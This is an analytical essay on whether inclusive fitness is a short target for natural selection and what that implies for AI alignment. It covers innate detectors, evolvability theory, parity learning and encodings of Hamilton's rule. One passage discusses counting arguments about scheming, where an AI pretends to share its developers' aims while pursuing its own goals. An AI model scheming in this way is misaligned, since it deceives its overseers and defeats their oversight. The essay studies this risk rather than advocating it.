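Opponents replied that ideas such as illness and sleep are themselves learned, so the genome would have to find them first. They added that cultures understand death differently, and that children often have to be told it isn't a long sleep. If an aversion to death were innate, they would expect children to acquire it as soon as they had the concept. The critic answered that the concepts need to share only the features that mattered to human ancestors. For example, people who believe in ghosts still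 agree that the dead have much less influence on the world. Turner allowed that such a mechanism is possible in theory, but compared it to AI safety proposals that nobody can immediately refute and that usually fail when tried.

Even if the method works for trees and death, it doesn't work for inclusive fitness, because a test can only select among concepts that a brain has already formed. Feeding a child, sharing with a sister and defending a cousin fit "the good of my family" as well as they fit "the spread of my genes". Early humans had only the first concept, so a test using these examples would have selected the wrong one.

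### Innate detectors as teachers

Steve Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, works on a related puzzle about social instincts. He divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which starts out mostly random and learns during life, and a steering subsystem in the hypothalamus and brainstem, where the genome specifies the circuits. The neuroscientist who wrote Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* made a compatible proposal in 2016, that evolution gave the brain many highly specific cost functions that train different parts of the cortex.

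Byrnes, in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, imagines that an acquaintance called Rita makes a remark about politics that implies she thinks he is stupid. The remark ought to trigger an innate wish to feel liked and admired. But his knowledge of Rita, politics and hints consists of patterns in an unlabeled, learned data structure, probably several gigabytes in size, so the genome cannot wire those patterns to the instinct in advance. A learning process could make the connection, but only if it received a signal when it was right. Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem. He admits that a reader could conclude that the problem has no solution and that the cortex does not learn from scratch, but he disagrees.

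Byrnes's worked example of a solution is imprinting. A gosling follows whatever suitable object it saw between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, which in nature is almost always its mother. Byrnes suggests that during those hours an innate image processor in the midbrain responds to anything roughly like a mother, and sends a signal that trains a separate circuit to respond strongly to whatever the gosling is looking at. When the period ends, the training stops permanently and the circuit keeps its settings. The circuit now recognises one particular goose. The genome specified where its output goes, so innate circuits can use that output to reward the gosling for getting close to her. The image processor is crude, which is why goslings also imprint on boots and boxes. Byrnes calls the account plausible and says he has not read the imprinting literature deeply.

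When commenters raised imprinting under Turner's essay, he replied that it relies on things the animal can see, so it does not show a genome locating a learned concept. Imprinting does start from visible cues, but it ends with a drive aimed at an individual whose appearance the genome could not have contained. A short innate description determines what a much richer learned description refers to, so the genome's inability to refer to a learned concept is a weaker obstacle than it sounds.

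In a later preprint, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), Byrnes extends the idea to thoughts about things that are not present. A simple detector in the brainstem reacts to skittering shapes, so it mistakenly responds to centipedes and misses an odd-looking venomous spider that sits still. Each time it fires, it trains a predictor elsewhere in the brain to learn which of the person's current thoughts accompany the reaction. Later, the word "spider", or the news that one is behind the sofa, is enough to cause alarm. The brainstem also forces attention onto the spider at the critical moment, because otherwise someone daydreaming about Taylor Swift might learn to fear her. Detectors for faces and voices could similarly produce a signal that is active whenever a person thinks of another human being. Byrnes regards the detectors and predictors as "rock-solid", but the particular social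 instincts he builds from them as speculative.

None of these mechanisms can specify inclusive fitness, because each needs a detector that responds to some signal. A detector for kin can use signs that usually accompany kinship, such as having shared a home in childhood. The concept it trains will be of the people who show those signs rather than their genes, because no signal available to early humans separated a relative's genes from the relative.

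### Control systems older than the cortex

Turner's most persistent critic thought the discussion should have started with systems older than the cortex. Animals found food, avoided danger and reproduced long before they had a cortex, and many organisms do this without any neurons. Early animals already had systems that tracked hunger or threat, and when the cortex evolved, natural selection could connect it to these systems through interoception, the sense of the body's internal state. The cortex learns to predict what it senses, including the signals from the body, so its concepts of dangerous things become tied to the old fear system as they form. The critic said anyone can test this, because just thinking about a threatening person with a weapon sets off the bodily reaction.

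Turner agreed that he should have discussed this. He asked for evidence that the connection gives genomes access to abstract concepts, and he did not see how it would make love of one's family easier to specify. But he also qualified his earlier argument that a detector for the smell of food is simpler to specify than one for the concept of food, a concession that affects every claim about length in this part of the debate. "Simpler", he now wrote, "gets weird in the presence of uncertain initial conditions". Perhaps an ancestor with a much simpler model of the world evolved a circuit that detected food in that model, and humans inherited it.

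If A is that ancestor's genome, the description length of a new goal x for its descendants is K(x|A,E), the length of x given both A and experience E. This may be much smaller than K(x|E), but nobody knows enough about A to calculate the difference. A lineage's reference language therefore changes as it evolves, and a goal that was long for a worm may be short for a monkey. Turner did not think any one such history probable, but together they left him unsure. The uncertainty is greatest for hunger, fear and sex, which older organisms already had to regulate. It matters much less for inclusive fitness, because the critic's bodily variables do not include anything like a count of gene copies.

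### The objection from heritable values

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, disputed the inaccessibility argument using evidence from behaviour genetics, the study of how genetic differences contribute to differences between people. He was criticising shard theory, Pope and Turner's account of human values as learned tendencies that grow out of crude innate reward circuitry and become active in particular contexts. Miller considers it a relatively "blank slate" theory. He cites a 2015 analysis of twin studies covering 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins. The average heritability, the share of the variation in a trait that is associated with genetic variation, was 0.49, and the family that twins grew up in usually made a negligible difference. Miller says political values are about 40 per cent heritable, and that religious and moral values are heritable too.

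He also thinks the argument would rule out organs that did evolve. A genome can't inspect a finished heart or retina and copy the design back into DNA, but hearts and retinas evolved because variants that happened to build slightly better ones spread.

This analogy overlooks Turner's difficulty, which is that a retina develops in the same place in every embryo, while the place of a learned concept depends on the person's experience. Pope and Turner replied that their claim is about mechanisms and predicts no particular level of heritability. Pope's rough guess for the heritability of an average trait was 50 per cent, almost exactly the figure Miller cites. Byrnes accepts the twin studies and explains them through innate rewards that differ between people. Someone whose rewards make authoritarian ideas attractive may never meet such ideas in a sheltered childhood, but will probably meet them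 as an adult. This would also explain why the heritability of behavioural traits tends to rise with age, a finding that Miller holds against shard theory.

Byrnes does not think the innate part is crude. He guesses that describing the reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of pseudocode, and describing everything an adult likes or wants would take millions or billions. Nobody has written either description, but if he is right, genes could influence values in many ways without referring to those values.

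A commenter on Turner's essay suggested looking for a gene whose only effect is to change how its carriers think about seeking power. Such a gene could be stronger evidence than other genetic findings, because it would show that genes can control a single concept, however indirectly. But it is unlikely to be found, since Miller himself reports that many genes influence each trait and that each gene influences many traits.

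Miller came closer to Hubinger than to Pope and Turner on one point. He recalled an idea from the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby that a genome need not specify what a growing child can count on meeting in the world. Children everywhere meet objects that fall and events that have causes, so the genome can leave much of intuitive physics to experience. This is the saving K(x) − K(x|E), which is available for gravity and for mothers but not for genes.

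### Proxies and the missing concept

The view accounts well for the goals humans have. Sweetness, pain, warmth, sex and the company of familiar people are all closely tied to a sensory signal or a bodily state. The view also accounts for the kinds of mistakes these goals cause. A gosling follows a boot because the boot resembles a mother in the few respects that the innate detector responds to. The mere existence of proxies is weaker evidence for the view, because slow reasoning and late rewards would produce proxies even in a species with an innate concept of a gene.

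Whether natural selection could have built a concept of inclusive fitness with more time is an open question. Turner's stated position allows it, since he grants that with enough selection even a circuit for detecting thoughts about other people might evolve. But he has also written that evolution couldn't possibly have tied human values to inclusive fitness in its abstract form. Length alone does not rule the concept out, because genomes already specify retinas and immune systems, which also have long descriptions.

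The order in which the parts would have to appear may be a greater obstacle. Natural selection usually works by small steps, each of which has to be useful, or at least not very harmful, given what the organism already has. Early versions of the retina were useful because they could tell light from dark. A partial model of DNA would do nothing for an animal that had no model of how its actions affect the spread of its genes, and even a complete one would have to guide behaviour better than hunger and affection already did. Hubinger and his co-authors expect a process of this kind to first produce organisms that are good at pursuing proxies, and only "possibly" ones that pursue the criterion itself.

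Some people now learn the concept of inclusive fitness at school or university, usually after their tastes and attachments have formed, and biologists who understand it still want ice cream. Natural selection could attach a drive to the concept only if the concept appeared reliably in most brains over many generations. Hamilton introduced it only two or three generations ago, and most people have never heard of it.

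## The view that description length is the wrong question

People who disagree about whether inclusive fitness is simple also disagree about which language to measure it in, but both sides assume that its description length helps explain why humans do not pursue it. Kaj Sotala, who writes about AI safety and psychology, and Pope reject that assumption. Sotala argues that natural selection never had a single target whose length anyone could measure. Pope argues that the result of a search depends on how the search works, which may have little to do with the target's length in a general-purpose language.

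### Fitness as a measure of selection strength

Sotala (2023), in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, imagines breeding moths for a light colour. Each moth has two copies of a colour gene, which comes in a light and a dark variant. Of his 100 moths, 36 have two light copies, 48 have one of each and 16 have two dark copies. He breeds all of the first group, three quarters of the second and half of the third, and each passes on 100 copies. The light variant goes from 120 copies to 5,400, a fitness of 45, and the dark variant from 80 copies to 2,600, a fitness of 32.5.

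Sotala finds it odd to say that this breeder is optimising for fitness. The breeder wants light moths, and the two numbers measure how strongly he favours them. If he had bred for dark moths, the dark variant would have had the higher fitness, because whichever variant a breeder selects is by definition the fitter one. The equations stay the same when birds do the selecting.

The trait that natural selection favours keeps changing. Light peppered moths were the norm in England until factories blackened some cities, where dark moths became better camouflaged. Light moths came back when the pollution fell. Some bacteria make a toxin together with an antidote. While they are rare, the toxin helps them by killing competitors. Once all the survivors have the antidote, the toxin only wastes energy, so selection works against it, and later against the antidote too. The bacteria are then defenceless,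 and the cycle can start again. Selection can even lower a population's average fitness, as when bushes evolve into trees that shade one another and have less energy left for fruit.

If Sotala is right, a full description of what selection favoured in human ancestors is a long list of traits, many of which selection later opposed. He thinks people still have most of the desires on that list, including separate desires for sex, having children and looking after them. They also limited their families long before modern contraception, and foragers had fewer children than farmers. His alternative title, *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties*, gives his conclusion for AI. Developers would train a system on one constant objective, so he expects it to keep to that objective at least as well as people have kept to their evolved desires, though he regards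 this as weak evidence.

The best reply came from the commenter leogao, who conceded that "inclusive fitness is the objective" is sloppy shorthand but denied that the favoured traits are random. They are "not drawn from a hat", because light moths spread when being light helps moths survive and reproduce. A breeder can pick a colour at random and then arrange the moths' surroundings so that this colour has the higher fitness. In nature, the existing surroundings determine which colour is favoured. Survival and reproduction are therefore closer to what selection optimises than any particular colour is.

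This reply restores a single object to describe, the function w(t, e), which gives the reproductive success of trait t in environment e, where e includes the other organisms present. When soot darkens the trees, e changes but w stays the same. A description of w doesn't need to list every trait that selection has ever favoured, just as a description of multiplication doesn't need to list products. Another commenter on Sotala's essay made a similar point about neural networks. Their training also seems to have a shifting target when viewed one step at a time, because each step aims to reduce the loss on the current batch of examples.

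Sotala's examples count more against the step from the criterion to an inner goal. Human ancestors encountered only the values of w for their own traits and environments, and many proxies would have given nearly the same values there. When a critic raised the example of sperm banks, Sotala replied that they did not exist in the ancestral environment, so selection could not have favoured using them.

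He also accepts a weaker version of the argument from evolution, in which drives persist while their consequences change, so a system trained in one setting may not do what its developers intended in another. leogao thinks this version is enough to support the warning about AI. It does not depend on the description length of inclusive fitness.

### Explaining the outcome by the process

Pope's (2023) objection would apply even if natural selection had a fixed and very short target. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* responds to the idea that an AI system's abilities could suddenly spread to many new areas while its good behaviour does not. People who expect this often cite human evolution. Pope attributes the human case to evolution's two nested processes, learning within a lifetime and selection across generations. A brain that updates itself twice a second makes about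 1.2 billion updates in twenty years. Natural selection then makes one small change to the population's genes, and everything the brain learned is lost except what it passed on through culture.

Pope says the near-total mismatch between human values and inclusive fitness was easy to predict from this arrangement. He does not mention the length of the target, and a shorter or longer criterion would have had the same effect, because the brain's learning signals are not computed from it. To explain the lesson for AI, he describes a car company whose cars explode because it fits landmines as hubcaps. Other car makers can learn from its record only not to do the same.

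His comparison depends on how closely AI training resembles evolution, which is a separate dispute. But it implies that a target's short description is not enough to show that a process will find it, because the steps of the process also have to lead there.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, make a related objection to an argument about scheming, in which an AI system pretends to share its developers' aims while pursuing its own. The argument is that a schemer can have many different goals while a non-schemer must have benign ones, so there are more possible schemers and training will probably produce one. Belrose and Pope point out that the same reasoning predicts that neural networks never work on new data. Far more functions fit the training examples and fail on new data than fit them and succeed, yet trained networks often succeed.

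One reply is that engineers spent years finding methods that avoid this failure, and nobody has yet done the same for scheming. That may be true, but if so, the outcome depends on the method, and a count of possibilities alone doesn't predict it. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, likens such counts to a creationist argument that working proteins are too rare among all possible ones to have arisen by chance. A chain of 100 amino acids has about 10^130 possible sequences, and random draws would almost never produce a useful one. But evolution modifies proteins that already work, rather than drawing at random from the whole set.

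Description length improves on a plain count of targets by halving a target's weight for every extra bit in its description. These weights are still an assumption about the search, and testing that assumption requires a theory of what searches can reach.

### Valiant's model of evolvability

The computer scientist Leslie Valiant published a mathematical model of this kind in 2009. In his model, an organism meets conditions x, each a row of n yes-or-no signals, with probabilities D(x). For each condition there is a best response f(x), either +1 or −1, and Valiant calls f the ideal function. The organism's genome encodes a rule r for responding, and its performance is

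Perf(r) = Σ D(x) f(x) r(x),

summed over all conditions. This equals the share of conditions in which the organism responds correctly minus the share in which it responds wrongly. A perfect rule scores 1, and a coin toss scores 0 on average.

In each generation, the current rule produces a limited number of mutants, and each mutant meets a limited sample of conditions. A mutant counts as beneficial if its measured performance exceeds the parent's by a set margin. One of the beneficial mutants replaces the parent. If there are none, a roughly equal mutant does. A class of functions is evolvable if this process gets close to a perfect score for every ideal function in the class, using numbers of generations, mutants and trials that grow no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n³, rather than doubling with each extra signal.

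Performance plays the role of fitness here, and its formula is equally short for every ideal function. Yet some classes of functions are evolvable and others are not, so the length of the selection criterion cannot explain the difference. In this model, at least, a short criterion is no reason to expect evolution to succeed.

Vitaly Feldman showed in 2008 that the evolvable classes are exactly those a learner can learn from correlational queries. In each query, the learner proposes a function g and receives only an estimate, within some margin of error, of the average of g(x)f(x) over all conditions x, where f(x) is the right response to x. A mutant's performance is an average of this type, so the learner can imitate evolution. Feldman proved the harder converse by constructing mutations that make an evolving population carry out the learner's queries.

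Varun Kanade, Valiant and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan later used this result to show that any evolvable class can also evolve while the ideal function slowly drifts. So a moving target of the kind Sotala describes is not an obstacle in itself, as long as it moves slowly enough.

### A short target that gives no signal

Suppose an animal receives 50 signals, each equally likely to be on or off. Its best response is to act if an odd number of the signals in a hidden subset are on, and otherwise to do nothing. This rule is a parity function. Describing it takes 50 bits to state the subset, one for each signal, plus a short instruction to check whether a count is odd.

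There are 2^50 possible subsets, about 1.1 quadrillion. Suppose a mutant's rule is also a parity function and gets 49 of the 50 signals right, but includes one that does not belong. Its response is wrong whenever that signal is on, which happens half the time, so its performance is 0. A rule that gets ten signals wrong also has a performance of 0. Two parity rules disagree exactly when an odd number of the signals that belong to only one of their subsets are on. Switching any one of those signals changes whether that number is odd or even, so the rules disagree in exactly half of all conditions.

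Other types of rule do not help either. For any rule with responses of +1 and −1, the squares of its correlations with all 2^50 parity functions add up to 1. At most a million of them can therefore have a correlation larger than 0.001 in size, and the chance that a randomly chosen hidden parity function is one of these is less than one in a billion. Natural selection in Valiant's model therefore has no detectable improvements to select until it reaches almost exactly the right answer by chance.

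Sixty random conditions with their correct responses are nearly always enough to identify the subset, so the difficulty is not a lack of information. Each condition gives one equation in 50 unknowns, and a computer can solve the equations almost instantly by the method schoolchildren use for simultaneous equations. But that method needs the individual responses, and selection in the model works only from averages.

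Gradient descent usually has the same trouble. The hidden rule affects each component of the gradient through an average of the correct response multiplied by a function that does not depend on the rule. With 50 signals, this average is typically about 2^−25 of that function's size, or three parts in a hundred million. Chance variation in a batch of a million examples is about one part in a thousand, which is large enough to hide it. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Ohad Shamir and Shaked Shammah reported in 2017 that networks they trained on parity did worse as the number of signals grew, and at around 30 signals did no better than chance after a reasonable training time.

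There are exceptions. Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon proved that gradient descent on one example at a time can learn parity if someone designs the network specially, because the network can then imitate a different algorithm. Ordinary networks can also learn parity when the subset is known to be small. In 2022, Boaz Barak and colleagues found that they do so in roughly the time expected from the number of possible subsets, which is only 19,600 for three signals out of 50.

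If a partial model of genes was as useless to early humans as a nearly correct parity rule is to the animal, natural selection could have failed to give them the concept of inclusive fitness, however short its description.

### A long target that is easy to learn

Now suppose there are a million signals, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the correct output is a weighted sum of them, with each signal having its own arbitrary weight. If each weight takes ten bits, the rule takes ten million bits, and almost no such list of weights can be compressed by much.

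Gradient descent learns this rule easily. Let w_i be the correct weight for signal i and v_i the learner's current weight. If the loss is half the average squared error, then the gradient for weight i is

v_i − w_i,

because the signals are independent and the errors in the other weights average out. Each weight moves towards its correct value whatever the others are doing. With a step size of 0.1, the remaining error shrinks by a tenth at each step, and after 100 steps it is less than a thirty-thousandth of what it was. Partial success counts here, since a learner that has half the weights right does better than one that has a third of them right. Paul Valiant proved that linear rules like this one can also evolve, in a version of the evolvability model with numerical outputs.

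The linear rule is about 200,000 times as long as the parity rule but far easier to find. Switching to another reasonable universal machine would not reverse the ranking by length, because the gap is nearly ten million bits. No pair of interpreters of the size Kolmogorov had in mind could close it. The invariance theorem, which gave the defender of inclusive fitness a stable ranking, also makes this one stable, but it is wrong about which rule is harder to find.

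Description length does affect how much data a learner needs. The linear rule takes ten million bits to specify, so a learner needs about a million examples to identify it, compared with about fifty for the parity rule. But length doesn't measure the computation needed to find the rule from the data. Arguing that natural selection had plenty of time to learn a short target accounts for the data but not for this computation.

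### The reply from simplicity bias

A defender of description length can answer that parity is an unusual case and that real searches tend to find short things. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, an essay by an AI safety researcher, partly supports this. It contrasts gradient descent with human programmers, who usually look for the shortest program that solves a problem and worry about speed later. Gradient descent adjusts the weights of a computation whose size is fixed in advance, so it can't use a short program that takes too long to run. The essay concludes that gradient descent favours short descriptions weakly, if at all, but that evolution does favour them, because everything innate has to fit in the genome.

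A commenter disagreed about gradient descent. Training starts from random weights, and the commenter thought a random start is more likely to be near a simple behaviour because simple behaviours fill more of the space of possible weights than complicated ones. The essay's author replied with a counterexample, a network consisting of a single square matrix of weights. Every setting of the weights gives a different behaviour, and the simpler behaviours fill almost none of the space.

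In 2018 Kamaludin Dingle, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis published a general bound that helps to decide between them. It applies to a map f that turns inputs of n bits into outputs, such as a genotype-phenotype map or the parameter-function map of a neural network. Let P(x) be the probability that a random input produces output x. Then

P(x) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(x) − b),

where K̃(x) is an estimate of the complexity of x, usually from a compression program, and a and b are constants that depend on the map but not on x. If a is 1 and b is 0, an output of 10 bits can have a probability of at most about one in a thousand, and an output of 30 bits at most about one in a billion.

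The bound comes from a short argument about codes:

1. Someone who has f and n can run f on all 2^n inputs and count how often each output appears, which gives P(x) for every x. This may take an astronomical amount of time, but Kolmogorov complexity does not count time.
2. From these probabilities they can build a code that gives frequent outputs short codewords. Claude Shannon's theory of communication guarantees a code in which the codeword for x is about log₂(1/P(x)) bits long.
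3. The codeword describes x to anyone who has f and n, so K(x|f, n) ≤ log₂(1/P(x)) + O(1).
4. Rearranged, this gives P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x|f, n) + O(1)).

If f and n have short descriptions, knowing them saves few bits, and K(x|f, n) is close to K(x). Dingle, Camargo and Louis then replaced K, which is uncomputable, with the estimate K̃, and added the constants to allow for the difference. They didn't prove this last step, but they tested the approximation on several maps. Other researchers have since measured this kind of bias in biology and in neural networks.

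The bound restores some of the predictive power that description length seemed to lose in the parity example, but only in one direction. It is an upper bound on how often an output appears, so a complicated output can't appear often, but a simple one may still almost never appear. Dingle, Camargo and Louis found that the bound is close for most inputs but can be far too high for many outputs. The argument from evolution depends on the other direction, that natural selection had a good chance of instilling inclusive fitness because its description is short.

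The bound also depends on the map. Someone could build a map that produces a chosen million-bit string t for half of all inputs, but its description would have to contain t, so K(t|f, n) is tiny and the bound holds. Such a map plays the same role as the machine built for one target. A map that gives a different output for every input, like the single matrix, has no bias, because every output has probability 2^−n. The commenter was therefore right about maps that have short descriptions and send many inputs to the same output, and the essay's author was right about the matrix.

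P(x) also describes random inputs, whereas natural selection and gradient descent favor some inputs over others. A random setting of a million weights would almost never match the linear rule, but gradient descent finds it in a hundred steps because the data guide each step. For evolution, the bound concerns which variants mutation is likely to produce, and whether selection keeps them depends on how much they benefit their carriers.

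### A predictive test for a reference language

These results suggest that a reference language is the right one for a search process only if, across many targets, the process reaches those with shorter descriptions in that language more often or sooner. No universal machine meets this condition for gradient descent on the parity and linear rules. A language that describes rules by the weight each signal has would order these two rules correctly, because parity over many signals is hard or impossible to write in it.

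The test is too easy to pass if people can choose the language after seeing the results. Suppose a process finds target x with probability Q(x). A code that gives x about log₂(1/Q(x)) bits then predicts the process perfectly, but it only restates those probabilities in another notation. If inclusive fitness is the only case, any language that gives it a long description would appear to explain why humans do not pursue it, and any language that gives it a short one would appear to show that natural selection is bad at instilling simple goals.

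To avoid this, someone would have to choose the language on other grounds, or by using other goals such as hunger, fear and attachment to parents, before applying it to inclusive fitness. The critics' language of sensory signals works well for human goals, but its proponents knew those goals before they proposed it. Animals whose senses and surroundings differ from ours would provide a fairer test. To draw a conclusion about AI, a defender would need to repeat the test on neural networks, with the same target and a language suited to gradient descent.

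## Writing inclusive fitness in four languages and counting the bits

People who argue over whether inclusive fitness is simple disagree first about how much its description length depends on the language. Writing it in four languages and counting the symbols gives a partial answer. The languages are the algebra of Hamilton's rule, the code of a simulated world, a population geneticist's records, and the signals an animal gets from its senses.

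Choosing one symbol from a vocabulary of 32 takes log₂ 32 = 5 bits, so a program takes five bits per symbol. Operators come before the things they act on, so brackets are unnecessary and rb > c becomes `> × r b c`. A count is exact if someone has written out the program, although a shorter program for the same thing may exist. Otherwise it is a guess. With a vocabulary of 1,024 symbols, every bit count would double.

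### Algebra

Hamilton's rule has five symbols in this notation and takes exactly 25 bits. (Biologists omit the multiplication sign, which saves five bits.) The 25 bits single out one of about 34 million strings of five symbols. They do not include the meanings of r, b and c, which the program uses without defining.

### A simulated world

Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé needed definitions that a computer could run, because they wanted to reward simulated agents for inclusive fitness. In Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, each agent has a genotype, which is a list of n numbers that stand for gene variants. The similarity h of two agents is the share of positions at which their lists agree. An agent's inclusive reward R is the sum of all payoffs, including its own, weighted by similarity:

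h(i, j) = (1/n) Σ_k [g_i(k) = g_j(k)],

R(i) = Σ_j h(i, j) P(j).

The square bracket equals 1 if the two variants are the same and 0 if they differ, and P(j) is the payoff of agent j. As a program, this is

`sum j × P j mean k = g i k g j k`

where i and j stand for agents and k for a position in the genotype. It has 14 symbols and costs exactly 70 bits. The program takes for granted a list of agents, genotypes it can read and payoffs that already measure fitness.

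Hamilton's rule follows from this reward. In the games that Rosseau and colleagues used, an agent that cooperates loses c and gives its opponent b, whatever the opponent does. Cooperating therefore changes the agent's inclusive reward by hb − c, which is positive when hb > c. Agents with the genotypes 1111 and 1110 have a similarity h of 3/4, so each does better by cooperating if b > 4c/3.

Rosseau and colleagues tested this on agents that learned by trial and error. In one simulation, each of the 64 agents had a different genotype, with six positions and two possible variants at each. All the agents played against one another at every step. An agent could recognise each opponent but could not see its genotype or remember its past moves. The agents learned to cooperate with those whose similarity to them exceeded c/b. If b is twice c, for example, the rule predicts that an agent will cooperate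 with the 22 agents (itself included) that match it in at least four positions, and defect against the 22 that match it in at most two. Without the inclusive reward, every agent defected.

In the other simulation, agents could not tell their opponents apart, so they had to treat them all alike. They belonged to eight communities of eight agents, and each community had its own genotype. Cooperation was more common when few connections led outside the community, when b was large compared with c, and when agents received the inclusive reward. Some cooperation also appeared without that reward.

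In both simulations, only the reward function reads genotypes. The agents learn which opponents to help without acquiring a concept of a gene. Pope's objection that fitness comes too late to serve as a reward does not apply either, because the simulator computes the reward immediately after each move.

However, similarity is not the relatedness in Hamilton's rule. In a population with one agent of each genotype, two agents picked at random agree in half their positions on average, so a similarity of 1/2 corresponds to a relatedness of zero. (Relatedness here is 2h − 1.) The inclusive reward still favours helping such a stranger whenever b is more than twice c, although a gene for doing so would decline. To correct this, the program has to subtract the average similarity in the population:

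`sum j × P j − mean k = g i k g j k mean x mean y mean k = g x k g y k`

Here x and y run over all agents. Each agent's weight, including the agent's own, is half its relatedness, but halving every weight does not change which action is best. The program has 28 symbols and takes 140 bits, twice as many as before.

Even the longer program does not compute inclusive fitness as Hamilton defined it, because it counts each neighbour's whole payoff instead of only the part the agent causes. Grafen (1982) warned biologists against this kind of sum in *How not to measure inclusive fitness*. In Rubin's example, an animal with three offspring has an inclusive fitness of 2.5. If its sibling has four offspring in all, the simple sum gives 3 + 1/2 × 4 = 5.

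The error matters most in comparisons between animals, because an animal with many prolific siblings gets a high score even if it does nothing. It matters less when one agent is choosing between actions, since any payoff the agent cannot influence is the same whatever it does. Replacing `P j` with `E i j`, the part of j's payoff that i causes, corrects the error and adds one symbol, bringing the total to 145 bits, but it works only if the simulator records who caused what.

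Those 145 bits are part of g, the number of bits needed to specify inclusive fitness beyond the definitions of bodies and offspring that it shares with human values. The rest of g would specify how to read gene variants from molecules and how to work out what would have happened without a given act of help. A simulator can work out the latter by running the same scene again without the help.

Rosseau and colleagues also plan experiments in a richer world, where agents gather food, fight, reproduce and die, and propose three rewards for it. The first counts the distinct living genotypes, weighted by similarity, and takes 50 bits in the same notation. The second counts all living agents and takes 55. The third adds for births and subtracts for deaths, and takes 115 if the vocabulary has a letter for agents alive one step earlier. The 50-bit reward is the same for one copy of a genotype as for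 a thousand, so an agent that lived forever without reproducing would get as much as one that founded a large family. All three rewards are short, but they are different targets, and a bit count is no reason to call any one of them inclusive fitness.

### A population geneticist's records

A population geneticist who studies real organisms cannot run a scene again and has only records. Suppose that the records have three columns: an organism's genotype p, which is 1 if it carries the gene for helping and 0 if it does not, its partner's genotype q, and its number of offspring w. Relatedness is then the slope of the straight line that best predicts q from p. The benefit and the cost come from fitting

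w = α − cp + bq + e

so that the squares of the errors e add up to as little as possible. The constant α is baseline fitness. The coefficient b measures how much w rises with q among organisms that have the same p, and −c measures how much w rises with p among organisms whose partners have the same q. Statisticians call these partial regression coefficients.

The derivation in *The causal meaning of Hamilton’s rule* starts from an equation that George Price published in 1970. Without mutation or biased inheritance, it goes as follows:

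1. By Price's equation, the gene becomes more common exactly when Cov(w, p) > 0, that is, when carriers have more offspring on average than non-carriers.
2. Substituting the fitted line for w gives Cov(w, p) = −c Var(p) + b Cov(p, q) + Cov(e, p).
3. Fitting by least squares leaves errors that have no correlation with p, so the last term is zero.
4. Dividing by Var(p) and writing r for Cov(p, q)/Var(p) gives the condition rb − c > 0.

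To run the rule on the records, a program needs formulas for all three quantities:

r = Cov(p, q) / Var(p),

b = [Cov(w, q) Var(p) − Cov(w, p) Cov(p, q)] / D,

c = [Cov(w, q) Cov(p, q) − Cov(w, p) Var(q)] / D,

where D = Var(p) Var(q) − Cov(p, q)². Since D is positive and divides both b and c, the program can leave it out. If `V` followed by two letters stands for a covariance, the rest has 39 symbols and costs 195 bits. A statistician's vocabulary with ready-made symbols for regression slopes reduces this to 14 symbols, or 70 bits.

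Step 1 of the derivation is already a complete test of whether the gene spreads. In this notation it is `> V w p 0`, which has five symbols and takes 25 bits. This program gives the same answer as the 195-bit program for every possible set of records, so the rule needs at most 25 bits in this language. The shorter program has no terms for partners or relatedness.

All these counts are exact, but the records take a lot of work to collect. Someone has to tell organisms apart, sequence the gene, decide who counts as whose partner and follow each organism until it has had all its offspring.

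### The dispute over the regression form

In his 1964 derivation, Hamilton assumed that each act of help has fixed effects that add up. Later regression definitions produced the general version of Hamilton's rule, which cannot fail. Birch notes that it applies even when relatedness is zero, so biologists can reasonably disagree about what it explains.

Allen, Nowak and Wilson, in *Limitations of inclusive fitness*, call the regression method useless for predicting or interpreting evolution, partly because it cannot tell correlation from causation. Suppose carriers of a gene seek out partners that already have many offspring and then do nothing for them. The carriers' partners would have more offspring than other organisms, so the regression would show a benefit that the carriers did not provide. Allen (2025), in *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, adds that the method can't predict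 whether a gene will spread, because the calculation starts from data that already include the outcome.

Van Veelen (2025) replies to both camps in *The general version of Hamilton's rule* by deriving a family of rules, each belonging to a different model of how genes affect fitness. All of them give the right direction of selection for every population, including the rule `0 > c`, which has no term for partners. Generality is therefore no reason to prefer rb > c to the others. Van Veelen recommends choosing the model that fits the organisms and using its rule. With the right model, b and c stay constant when the make-up of the population changes.

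A numerical example shows what goes wrong otherwise. Suppose that helping costs one offspring and gives the partner one, and that if both partners help, each gains two more. The rule for this model, which David Queller proposed in 1985, is

r₁b₁ + r₂b₂ > c,

with b₁ = 1, b₂ = 2 and c = 1. Here r₁ is ordinary relatedness and r₂ = r₁ + (1 − r₁)f, where f is the share of the population that carries the gene. For half-siblings, r₁ is 1/4. If a tenth of the population carries the gene, the left side is 0.9 and the gene declines. If half the population carries it, the left side is 1.5 and the gene spreads.

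The classical rule gives the correct direction in both populations, but only because the regression changes the values of b and c. In the population where the gene is rare, b is 1.52 and c is 0.48. In the other, b is 2 and c is 0, although a helper still gives up one offspring. Written in algebra, Queller's rule has nine symbols and takes 45 bits, and each further term adds 20 bits.

The journal published several objections from reviewers of van Veelen's paper, along with his answers. One reviewer pointed out that his generalised version of Price's equation never applies where the original does not. Van Veelen agreed and kept the name only because he could not think of a better one. Another reviewer doubted that field biologists could estimate all the extra terms. Van Veelen answered that these biologists had been testing something that could not be false. A 2014 review lists 12 studies that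 set out to test Hamilton's rule, and he thinks all of them mistakenly assume that the rule can fail when regression defines the costs and benefits.

Some theorists define b and c by comparison with what would have happened without the help, which is closer to Hamilton's idea of removing the effects of neighbours. A rule with those definitions can fail, and it needs information that the three columns do not contain. So someone who calls Hamilton's rule simple can mean either a 25-bit rule about kin that is sometimes wrong, or a regression rule that is always right but whose shortest program leaves kin out.

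### An animal's cues

Animals cannot read genotypes from a table or a simulator, so they can only estimate relatedness from what they perceive. In *The architecture of human kin detection*, Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007) argue that a child cannot learn from experience alone which cues indicate kinship, because it would already have to know who its relatives are. They conclude that natural selection must have built in the cues.

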